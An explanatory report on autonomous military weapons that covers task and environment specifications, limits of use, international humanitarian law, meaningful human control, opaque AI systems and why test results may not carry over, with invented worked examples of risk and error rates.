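# Tasks, operating environments and limits of use for autonomous military systems

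## What it means to specify a task and an operating environment

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a military task without a person directing each step. Many such tasks involve no violence. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) describes work on supply convoys, cargo drones, reconnaissance robots and underwater mapping. Weapons are the contested case. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that armed forces have used weapons with some autonomy for decades, but only for tightly constrained tasks in narrow circumstances.

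Engineers design and test each system for a particular task in a particular operating environment, meaning the physical, civilian, electronic and enemy conditions in which it is meant to work. A context mismatch occurs when the conditions in use differ from these, and it can lead a weapon to strike the wrong thing even when every component works. Recognising a mismatch requires a specification, which states what the system is for and where it should work. The specification also determines the limits of use, which are the tasks, targets, places, times and conditions outside which nobody should use the system.

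### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

States have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and much of the debate borrows American wording. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by what the operator does, not by how technically sophisticated the system is. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

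A warship's close-in missile defence is a familiar autonomous weapon. Once the crew switch it on, its radar tracks anything flying towards the ship, and the system fires when a track matches the profile of an incoming missile. Firing is automatic because people could not identify the missile and fire in the seconds available. Crew members can watch and break off an engagement, so the Department would call the system "operator-supervised", but it is still autonomous because it does not need their approval to fire.

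A homing missile fired at a chosen target is semi-autonomous. A pilot selects one aircraft and launches the missile, and its seeker (the sensor in its nose) steers it onto that aircraft. Some homing missiles have seekers that switch on only in flight. The Department still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets in its field of view. The label therefore depends partly on the surroundings, because a seeker that would find only one ship in open water may find a dozen in a busy strait.

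The label also depends on how an armed force chooses to operate the weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. By some measures the drone could carry out a whole attack alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to strike. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon when it is operated that way.

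Sources disagree about whether some systems count as autonomous weapons. The Department leaves mines outside its policy, while Boulanin and colleagues class landmines among the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that picks targets and assigns drones to them should count as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had ordered the Department to update its policy within 90 days, and they wanted the update to include this change. If command software chooses the targets, a specification that covers only the drone leaves out the part that most needs limits.

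Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which target it will strike, when, or where. The user has settled these only in general terms, by specifying the task and operating environment.

### The parts of a specification

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives onto it. One example, Israel's Harpy, dates from the early 1990s and homes in on enemy radar transmitters. A specification for an invented loitering munition might look like this.

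| Part | Entry for the invented munition |
|---|---|
| Function | Search for radar transmitters and attack one |
| Target type | One model of air-defence radar, with a known frequency and pulse pattern |
| Area | A square of 5 km by 5 km |
| Duration | 30 minutes |
| Number of engagements | One, since the drone destroys itself |
| Civilian presence | No similar civilian radar on the air at launch |
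| Weather and terrain | Flat, open ground; wind below a stated speed |
| Communications | A working link to the operator |
| Expected countermeasures | Radars that switch off, decoy transmitters, jamming |
| Stop or ask | Ask if two transmitters match; abandon the attack if the link fails or time runs out |

The task consists of the function, the kind of target and the action the system may take. The target is the hardest of these to write down. A commander thinks of "an enemy air-defence radar", but the machine has only measurements, which its software compares with a stored target profile. Boulanin and colleagues list heat, weight, density, velocity, electromagnetic signature and images as examples of criteria a profile may contain. The software treats anything that fits the profile as a target, whoever owns it. Errors are therefore much less likely with a narrow profile of an object that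 only armed forces possess, such as an incoming missile, than with a profile that fits a common make of truck.

A target description can also become outdated, even if the weapon does not change. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a model of tank in general. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation no longer exists as the commander approved it, and it is unclear whether the drones may now search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

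Limiting the area reduces the number of objects that might fit the target profile, and limiting the duration leaves less time for people to move, surrender or arrive. Limiting the number of engagements restricts how often the system can repeat a mistake. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can make one wrong attack, while a gun with a full magazine can make several before anyone intervenes.

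The remaining entries describe the setting. Weather and terrain affect what sensors pick up and how well a vehicle moves, and Arkin and Sukhatme counted varied terrain and changes of season among the open technical problems for ground robots. Boulanin and colleagues propose assessing four properties of the setting as a whole: how predictable it is, how well users can observe it, how far they can control it, and how far an adversary can interfere. The open sea may rate well on the first three, because a navy can watch a wide area and warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out. A force in a city can do much less of this, so it has to rely more on narrowly defined targets, short missions and close supervision.

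The final entry, on when to stop or ask, covers cases where the other entries no longer hold. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its intended time, area and other constraints must end it or get further input from the operator. Asking requires a working link, which jamming can cut. Bondar and Mande note that most current drones fall or drift off course once they lose contact with their operators. A weapon built to keep operating without a link therefore needs a rule for what to do when it cannot ask, such as returning to a set place, cancelling the mission or destroying itself.

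Stopping can also be dangerous, because a missile defence that shuts down whenever its data look odd may leave a ship's crew undefended. The Department allows for this in its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements (force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack) to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets".

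### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars have faced a similar problem, and they call their solution the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a standard definition of this domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a company might limit its system to motorways in daylight without snow. The domain also sets the scope of testing. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, so the tests have to cover the essential scenarios inside the domain.

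Two refinements help when the idea moves to weapons. One concerns combinations. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts the concept to software that defends computer networks, writes the domain as a set of permitted combinations of asset, time window, data sensitivity and response. The same form suits a weapon:

permitted uses ⊆ targets × places × times × actions

The permitted uses are some of the possible combinations of task, target, place and time. An attack on a certain radar may be permitted on a mountain at night and forbidden beside a port at noon, even though that radar, a place beside a port, and noon each appear in some permitted combination. Separate lists of approved tasks, targets, places and times would not show which combinations are permitted.

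The other refinement is to set conditions for entering and leaving a domain. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) gives a domain entry conditions, invariants that must hold throughout, and exit conditions that also specify who takes over. In a motorway example, the vehicle may enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the road within 60 seconds. Entry and exit conditions each have a required level of confidence, which is useful because a system can rarely establish with certainty that it is within its limits. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a stated degree of certainty that the link works, that the position fix is right and that no protected object is nearby.

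This scheme is harder to apply in war because the enemy changes the conditions on purpose. Rain does not change in response to a car's sensors, so engineers can measure how often it rains, test in it, and expect next year's rain to resemble this year's. An opponent who learns that a drone homes on a certain radar signal will switch the radar off, broadcast the same signal from a cheap decoy, or put the real radar somewhere the drone is not allowed to strike. Last month's data then describe tactics the enemy no longer uses. Engineers call such a change in the statistics of the data "distribution shift."

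Deception can also prevent a system from detecting that it has left its specified operating environment. A driving system can hand back control when its sensors detect fog, but a good decoy produces normal-looking readings, so it triggers no exit condition. Deception is a further risk when rules widen a system's permissions in special circumstances. *SecODD* allows software to isolate important machines, which is otherwise forbidden, when there are signs of a severe ransomware attack and the system's integrity has recently been checked. If a weapon had a comparable rule, such as a wider target list when its ship is under attack, an enemy would have a reason to fake an attack.

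A stated domain can still be useful in war, but these difficulties are a reason to keep it small. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see what they can establish about AI agents that help commanders direct forces. It explains that testers don't need to list every possible behaviour, but the range of behaviour must be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. It concludes that the record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but that narrower claims, such as those confined to a "bounded mission envelope", are within reach if the methods mature. Command software is more changeable than most munitions, but the same reasoning applies to both.

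### Who knows what

Even with a good specification, no one person has all the necessary knowledge. Designers know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains and which assumptions about the setting went into the software, but they made those choices long before any particular attack, for an environment they could only anticipate. Testers know how one version of the system behaved at the points they sampled. As Richard and colleagues stress, such test evidence supports a claim about the weapon in the field only to the extent that the version, conditions and measures match those found there.

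The commander, who authorises or directs the system's use, knows the purpose of the mission, the intelligence on enemy forces and civilians, and what other friendly units are doing. The operator has the latest view, which may be live video or only symbols on a radar screen. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.

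The facts needed to recognise a danger are often split between different people. Suppose a designer knows that the invented munition's seeker cannot distinguish one civilian marine radar from the military model in its target profile, while the commander knows that fishing boats use a harbour at the edge of the search area. Either fact alone looks harmless, and only someone who knows both can see that an attack on a fishing boat is likely. Boulanin and colleagues therefore hold that users must understand the weapon and the environment well enough to be reasonably certain of the effects in that setting. They argue that careful design cannot replace judgement and control at the point of use.

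### An invented example: area and time

A calculation using the same invented munition and flaw shows how much depends on the two entries that a commander can most easily change. In this example, civilian radars that the munition's software could match to the target profile start transmitting at random, at a made-up average rate of 0.001 per square kilometre per hour, or one new emitter an hour in every 1,000 square kilometres. The calculation also assumes that none is transmitting at launch, that each stays on long enough for the seeker to detect it, and that they start transmitting independently of one another.

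The average number of civilian emitters the munition meets, m, is the rate multiplied by the area and the time. Under these assumptions, the number met follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. The chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. A search of 400 square kilometres for two hours gives m = 0.001 × 400 × 2 = 0.8, and a 55% chance. A search of 25 square kilometres for half an hour gives m = 0.0125, and about a 1.2% chance.

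| Area | Time | Average number met | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km² | 2 hours | 0.8 | 55% |
| 400 km² | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 18% |
| 25 km² | 2 hours | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 0.0125 | 1.2% |

The drone, seeker, software and flaw are the same in all four rows, so a test report on the munition would be the same for each. But on the largest mission the munition is more likely than not to encounter a civilian radar it could attack, while on the smallest it rarely encounters one.

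The system may encounter an emitter without striking it, because a real target may appear first or an operator may intervene. If one encounter in ten led to an attack, the largest mission would carry a risk of about 8%. The risk depends on location as well as size. If the small square were beside a harbour where civilian radars appear ten times as often, the chance of encountering one would rise from 1.2% to about 12%.

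Smaller limits can also reduce the chance of success. If military radars were scattered as randomly as civilian emitters, the smallest mission would also meet 64 times fewer of them, so it would be safer but much less likely to succeed. The small square is useful when intelligence already places the target inside it. A commander without that intelligence may be tempted to cover the larger area in pieces, but flying 64 of the smallest missions brings the average number of civilian emitters met back to 0.8. Limits on each flight therefore do not cap the risk of a whole campaign. To cap that risk, commanders also need a limit on the number of flights, or better information about where to send them.

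## Why the same weapon can be acceptable in one use and not in another

All four missions in that calculation use the same munition, but international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, could allow the smallest and forbid the largest. A few weapons, such as chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind, are unlawful everywhere. For most others, the law regulates the attack, so legality depends on what a force strikes, where and when, and how much civilian harm it should expect. Most ethical arguments about autonomous weapons also depend on the circumstances of use, although some critics reject any use against people.

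### Judging an attack before it happens

Three rules matter most. The rule of distinction allows forces to aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

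People have to apply all three rules to facts that change. A hotel is a civilian object until troops move in, and it becomes one again when they leave. Proportionality also compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Boulanin and colleagues point out that neither is easy to quantify and that nobody can fix the relation between them in numbers. A programmer therefore can't settle proportionality in advance with a formula.

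A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen tank has to judge whether attacking that tank is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so has to assess, before switching the weapon on, every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. This is the central legal claim of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

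The claim depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers disagree about. If it begins only when the software selects a target, no person is making a legal judgement at that moment. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues both say the attack begins when the weapon is activated. Boulanin and colleagues reason that from then on, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have found it yet. The law on mines provides a precedent, since several of the rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

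Under the ICRC's more detailed passages, users must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes and know enough to be reasonably satisfied that the attack won't be indiscriminate. This is less strict than a literal duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful, which would rule out almost any autonomous weapon because every sensor sometimes errs. The law sets no percentage below which a risk is automatically acceptable. If a commander could remove a 1.2% chance of meeting a civilian radar by waiting an hour for the fishing boats to leave, the commander still has a feasible precaution to take.

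How far ahead anyone can make these judgements depends on the type of target. Tanks, warships and military radars are what lawyers call military objectives by nature, and they will almost certainly still be military objectives in half an hour. Other objects qualify only because of their location or how the enemy uses or intends to use them. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not when it returns with civilians aboard. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It warns that a weapon targeting utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

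A narrow target profile deals with distinction better than with proportionality. A tank that stops beside a school still matches the profile, which contains no information about the school. The military advantage can also change. Destroying an air-defence radar may be worth a great deal an hour before an air raid but little after the aircraft have returned to base. Even against purely military equipment, a commander therefore needs limits on area and time to estimate the expected harm and advantage.

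### Legal review and normal use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review each new weapon and determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, the state must assess the weapon's normal use, as it expects that use to be at the time of the review. Reviewers don't have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can turn any rifle on civilians.

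Reviewers therefore need an autonomous weapon's specification to judge whether it is lawful. They can't decide whether a seeker distinguishes military radars from civilian ones without knowing which civilian radars it will encounter. According to the ICRC, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if users can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires, and a lawful weapon must be capable of meeting those standards in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Passing a review therefore means that the weapon can be lawful when used as expected, but doesn't approve any particular attack. The ICRC gives the example of a system that recognises a type of military troop carrier. Even if the system had passed its review, activating it where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, or without knowing what else might trigger it, would be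 an indiscriminate attack.

Relying on expected use is a weakness of the review, because the armed force buying the weapon states that use and its plans may change. A munition that reviewers assessed for the open sea may be the only one in stock when fighting reaches a port. If the review names the environments it covers, officers can at least see that its conclusion doesn't extend to the port.

Changes to the weapon cause a similar problem, because a software update can alter what the seeker accepts as a target. The extreme case is a system that keeps learning after activation, so the weapon used in the attack differs from the one the reviewers examined. The ICRC thinks such systems would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

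A review also covers only part of what the law requires. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write that lawful use presupposes the ability to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them back to the people responsible. Long before a war, reviewers can examine whether the effects can be foreseen, but limiting them falls largely to whoever commands the attack. The study found no general answer in existing law to how much human involvement these abilities require.

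### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues group the practical measures into three kinds of control. The first is control over the weapon's parameters of use, such as its target types, area, running time and means of deactivation. The second is control over the environment, for example by fencing off an area or using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third is supervision by people who have a real chance to step in.

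Each kind of control can make up for some weakness in the others. If a warship enters a busy harbour with its missile-defence gun switched on, the crew lose most of their control over the environment and have to compensate, perhaps by narrowing the sector in which the gun may fire or by requiring approval for each engagement. Sometimes a new setting requires a change to the weapon itself. The land-based version of the American Phalanx gun fires shells that destroy themselves in the air, because shells that miss their target over a base, unlike over the sea, could land on people living nearby.

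Boulanin and colleagues doubt that controls on the weapon alone will often be enough, because most battlefields change too much. They think human supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Supervision helps only if the person can see what has changed and has time to react.

The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always under real-time supervision. Many of these weapons are fixed in place. Mines are the main exception to this pattern, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines because of their effect on civilians. Experience with fixed, supervised guns therefore gives little guidance on mobile systems that search for targets near civilians, and the ICRC sees military investment moving toward such systems.

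The experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted disagreed about why these controls are necessary. Some think the controls are needed because of the limits of present technology, so a more capable weapon would need less control. Others believe that the law requires people to make the value judgements in an attack, however good the machine is. Both groups accept the three kinds of control as a minimum today, but if a machine became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, only the first group would be willing to relax them.

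In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single formula for human control fits every weapon and use. They criticise a Dutch proposal that places human control mainly at the planning stage. They say this may work for a bunker that planners have already located, but not for targets that turn up during the mission. They also reject rules strict enough to ban missile defences whose lawfulness few people dispute.

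Their alternative is a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of control.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere (default) |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere (default) |
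| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Targets located during planning; settings such as open sea or desert with no civilians present |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles, as with Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Levels 3 and 4 would be exceptions that states agree on internationally for specific weapons and uses. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for more human control, because they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

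These rules would restrict the invented munition more than a case-by-case assessment would. It loiters and looks for a radar that nobody has located, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to choose or at least approve the target, even over an empty desert. Boulanin and colleagues' approach might allow the munition to attack there without approval, provided the area was small, the flight short and the link reliable. Fixed rules are easier to teach and check, and they don't depend on a hurried commander's estimate of where civilians are, but they also forbid some attacks that would have been safe. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much one trusts commanders' information.

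### Tracking, tracing and trust

A person can approve every attack without having meaningful control, for instance if she presses a button whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what is missing in such cases. They derived two conditions for machines from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their conduct when it responds to reasons and the process behind it is their own.

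The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Near the fishing harbour, the invented munition fails this condition because it behaves the same whether or not a fishing boat is present, even though the commander has a strong reason not to attack one. Over a desert with no civilian radars, it attacks only what the commander has reason to attack.

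The tracking condition applies to people, procedures and machine together. If staff reliably search for civilian radars before launch and cancel the flight when they find one, the system as a whole responds to the reason for not striking them, even though the seeker can't. The limits of use are then part of how the system tracks that reason. If nobody carries out the search, the munition is no more responsive in the desert than elsewhere, and it avoids civilian radars there only by luck.

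The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets these requirements in the harbour case, because the designer and the commander each know only half of what makes the attack dangerous. Telling the commander about the seeker's flaw would help, but ordering the commander to sign for the munition would not, because signing adds no understanding.

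This is more demanding than the legal tracing that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe, which attributes an effect to a person or state so that they can be held responsible. A good record of who activated the weapon helps with that attribution, but it can't show that the person understood what would happen. That understanding also matters legally, since criminal liability for a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note. If understanding is divided among so many people that no one had the necessary knowledge, a court may be unable to convict anyone, although the operator can still be blamed informally.

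Neither condition has a defined threshold, and designers, commanders and nearby civilians may have conflicting reasons. But the two conditions explain why an operator may have control of the same, unmodified weapon in one place and not in another.

Heather Roff and David Danks reach a related conclusion in *"Trust but Verify"* (2018). They distinguish trust based on predictability, which people place in a bridge or a rifle, from trust in a comrade whose values, beliefs and dispositions they understand. The first kind is enough for most tools, but Roff and Danks argue that it won't be enough for truly autonomous weapons, because these won't behave predictably in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need the second kind, and the usual processes of acquisition, training and deployment give them no way to develop it.

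Their argument doesn't apply to every system that this report's definition covers. A crew can reasonably rely on a missile-defence gun to behave predictably, because its rules are simple and its setting is narrow. The argument applies much better to a system that adapts its tactics in a city. Militaries can also avoid the difficulty by restricting a system to conditions in which its behaviour is predictable. Soldiers then need calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the system works in the current conditions, and they need to notice when conditions move outside those limits.

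### Weapons that target people

This section has so far treated the type of target as one more thing to specify, like the area or duration, but some critics reject this when the targets are people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a 2016 meeting that letting machines determine when and where to use force against humans reduces them to objects, according to Boulanin and colleagues. If the wrong lies in letting a machine make that decision, neither greater accuracy nor a smaller search area removes it. Human Rights Watch, whose *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also covers uses outside war, wants a treaty to prohibit systems that target people. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push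 for binding global rules* (2026).

The ICRC's legal argument relies on how fast a person's status can change. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected from that moment, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that France, Belgium and some other states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it only as a sign of wanting to talk. A sensor may not be able to distinguish a man putting down his rifle from one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy may be a lawful target while doing so, and both thefts look the same on camera. Weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury could also, if used in large numbers, breach the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

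For these reasons the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also fears that they will spread to police forces and armed groups. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on these weapons, proposes wording for a ban on any system that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

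Ordinary weapons pose a difficulty for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't see the people in it, and the shell can't show mercy either. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim individually, much of conventional warfare fails the test. A supporter of the ban can answer that the gunner at least decides to fire at that place at that moment, whereas the user of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon supplies only a description of a person and lets the machine find matches. Some discretion is also lost, because soldiers sometimes hold fire on an enemy they could lawfully kill, such as one who is bathing. But the contrast between the gunner and the user is weaker when the gunner fires a long barrage at a map square and the autonomous weapon searches the same square for two minutes.

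The ICRC's ban would not cover a weapon that recognises tanks, even though tanks have people inside, and Boulanin and colleagues accept that the ethical concern could extend to them. It is hard to see why the crew's dignity should count for less than that of soldiers on foot. The legal argument for the distinction is stronger, because a tank is much more likely than a man in a field to remain a lawful target until the weapon arrives. The ICRC's distinction therefore seems easier to justify by what machines can reliably recognise than by dignity. On that basis, it could in principle change if machines became able to recognise surrender and injury, but the examples above show how difficult that would be.

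Amoroso and Tamburrini would require human approval for each attack even in a guarded border strip with no civilians, such as the Korean demilitarised zone, where South Korea deployed a robotic sentry called the SGR-A1, because a soldier there could still be wounded or surrendering.

A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons can coexist with judging other uses by their circumstances. The ICRC (2026) has written that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. In *Targeting people* (2019), the British campaign group Article 36 stresses that a ban on targeting people would not settle every other question about these weapons.

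### Systems that nobody can fully explain

If lawful use requires a user to foresee what a weapon will do, systems built on large neural networks appear hard to use lawfully. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two forms of opacity. In the first, a system is too large or too often retrained for anyone to inspect in practice. In the second, no one could understand it even in principle. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't understand, predict or explain to "blind firing", and Amoroso and Tamburrini would exclude AI weapons that can't give their operators intelligible reasons.

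People rely on many things whose inner workings they can't explain. A dog handler may know well when a dog will lose a scent without knowing anything about its neurons. Similarly, it may be enough to know how a weapon behaves in each condition it will meet. The ICRC's examples give this view some support. It says the user of a laser-guided bomb needs to understand the guidance well enough to know how smoke will affect it. For an autonomous weapon, it wants users to understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects, including those of enemy deception. Users can understand all of this without tracing a decision through the network's weights.

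Learning how a weapon behaves takes many trials, however. If testers run 300 independent trials in one fixed condition and see no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate in that condition is below about 1%. Three kinds of weather, four of terrain, day or night, and three levels of jamming make 72 conditions, so testers would need 21,600 trials to have the same assurance in each. A force that will use the weapon only over desert, in daylight and without jamming needs to test only the three kinds of weather, which takes 900 trials. The reply to the opacity objection is therefore much more convincing for a weapon with narrow limits of use.

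Test results are no guide to a weapon that changes its behaviour after activation, since they describe an earlier version. They are also weak evidence where an opponent looks for conditions that no tester tried, because a weapon that behaves well in two similar conditions may still behave badly in a third. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite research in which deliberately altered inputs caused learned systems to make mistakes that a person would easily have avoided.

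Wood and Rebera accept much of the worry about opacity and look to human judgement for the remedy. They hold that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system, but they make an exception when fatigue and overload would otherwise exhaust her capacity for judgement. In their example, a commander facing a growing enemy build-up can still make every important decision herself, but she will no longer be able to if the enemy opens another front. If simpler systems can't relieve her and her colleagues are equally stretched, she might then hand over one narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles and drones, and keep the rest. How much freedom she gives the system should depend on how well she knows it. With partial knowledge, she should set tight limits on where and when it operates, and if she doesn't understand it well enough to set limits, she shouldn't use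 it.

The advice is sound, but it assumes that people can learn where a system's abilities end. Wood and Rebera compare this to getting to know a new colleague. That takes many shared tasks with visible results, but an operator may see very few real engagements, or never learn whether a distant strike hit the right object. Wood and Rebera's exception also applies when the commander is closest to exhaustion, which is a bad time to decide for the first time what an opaque weapon may do. A force that expects to need the exception would do better to set its terms beforehand.

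### Trained operators under existing law

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that autonomous weapons need no new limits when trained operators use them in accordance with the existing law of war. His view has considerable merit. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon, and a commander who launches an indiscriminate attack breaks the law whatever the technology. The United States has also said at the UN talks that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, and Amoroso and Tamburrini take a similar position.

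Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the idea of human control is too limiting, because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every step. Many Western forces say they follow "mission command", in which a leader sets out the purpose, acceptable risk and desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want people to command capable machines in a similar way.

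The phrase "no new limits" can mean two things, though. It can mean that states need no new treaty, which is still disputed. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a clear mandate to negotiate one, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. The phrase can also mean that no one needs to set limits of use for each weapon beyond telling operators to obey the law. That second claim conflicts with existing law, which Deptula's argument relies on. A commander can't judge proportionality or take precautions without knowing roughly what the weapon might strike, and for an autonomous weapon that knowledge comes from limits on its targets, area and time. Someone who opposes a new treaty still has good reason to want those limits.

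Mission command doesn't remove the need for limits on use. It works with people partly because a lieutenant who finds a crowded market where the map shows an empty field will understand that the order no longer makes sense. A munition that matches radar signals to a profile won't understand this. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Where a machine can't understand the purpose of an order, the commander has to put more of that purpose into the limits.

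Training also can't make up for information that operators were never given, such as the flaw in the munition's seeker. An operator who is unaware of the flaw may know the law thoroughly, follow every procedure and still send the munition towards the harbour.

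## Why good test results may not carry over to a new environment

Tests often miss flaws because they take place in conditions unlike those of use, and nobody can warn operators about a flaw that testing missed. A system can score well in a careful, honest test and then do badly in a different environment with the same software.

### An average hides the conditions behind it

Most tests report an average. If p(c) is the share of cases that fall in condition c, and e(c) is the system's error rate in that condition, then

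overall error = Σ p(c) × e(c)

where Σ means adding up over all conditions. Take an invented program that looks for tanks in drone video. It errs on 5% of images in clear desert and on 60% when there is snow or cover. On a test range where 90% of the images show clear desert, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. In a northern winter, with 30% clear ground and 70% snow or cover, the figure is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 60% = 43.5%.

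The program performs as well in each condition as it did before, and only the mix of conditions has changed. Someone with the two separate error rates could have predicted the 43.5% before the move, but the average alone would not have been enough, because a program that errs on 10.5% of images in every condition would have earned the same score. Researchers working on target recognition in radar images still tend to publish the average. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 review, criticises the field's heavy reliance on single accuracy figures for failing to assess how well a method generalises.

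Separate error rates for each condition don't help if the new setting contains a condition that the testers never sampled, because the formula needs an error rate for that condition and nobody has measured one. They are also misleading if the error rate within a familiar condition changes, for instance because the enemy has welded cages onto its tanks.

An enemy can also choose the mix of conditions. If tank crews notice that vehicles under trees survive, they will park under trees, and the program's overall error rate will climb towards 60%. Against an intelligent opponent, the error rate in the worst condition they can bring about is often a better guide than the average.

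### Rare targets

The share of targets among the objects a system examines matters as much as the weather. Suppose a detector flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, and 1,000 vehicles pass. The proportion of its alarms that are false depends on how many of those vehicles are military.

| | Half are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 500 | 10 |
| Targets detected | 450 | 9 |
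| False alarms | 25 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 15% |

Test organisers have good reason to fill a range with targets, since they learn little about detection on a day without any. On most roads in wartime, though, most vehicles belong to civilians, and nearly all the aircraft above a Patriot air-defence battery can be friendly. When targets are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If only 1% of vehicles are targets, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05% for 95% of alarms to be right.

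Unlike snow, this change can't be seen in any single image, because each vehicle looks just like the ones in the test. It shows only in the alarm rate, which falls from 475 to about 59 per 1,000 vehicles.

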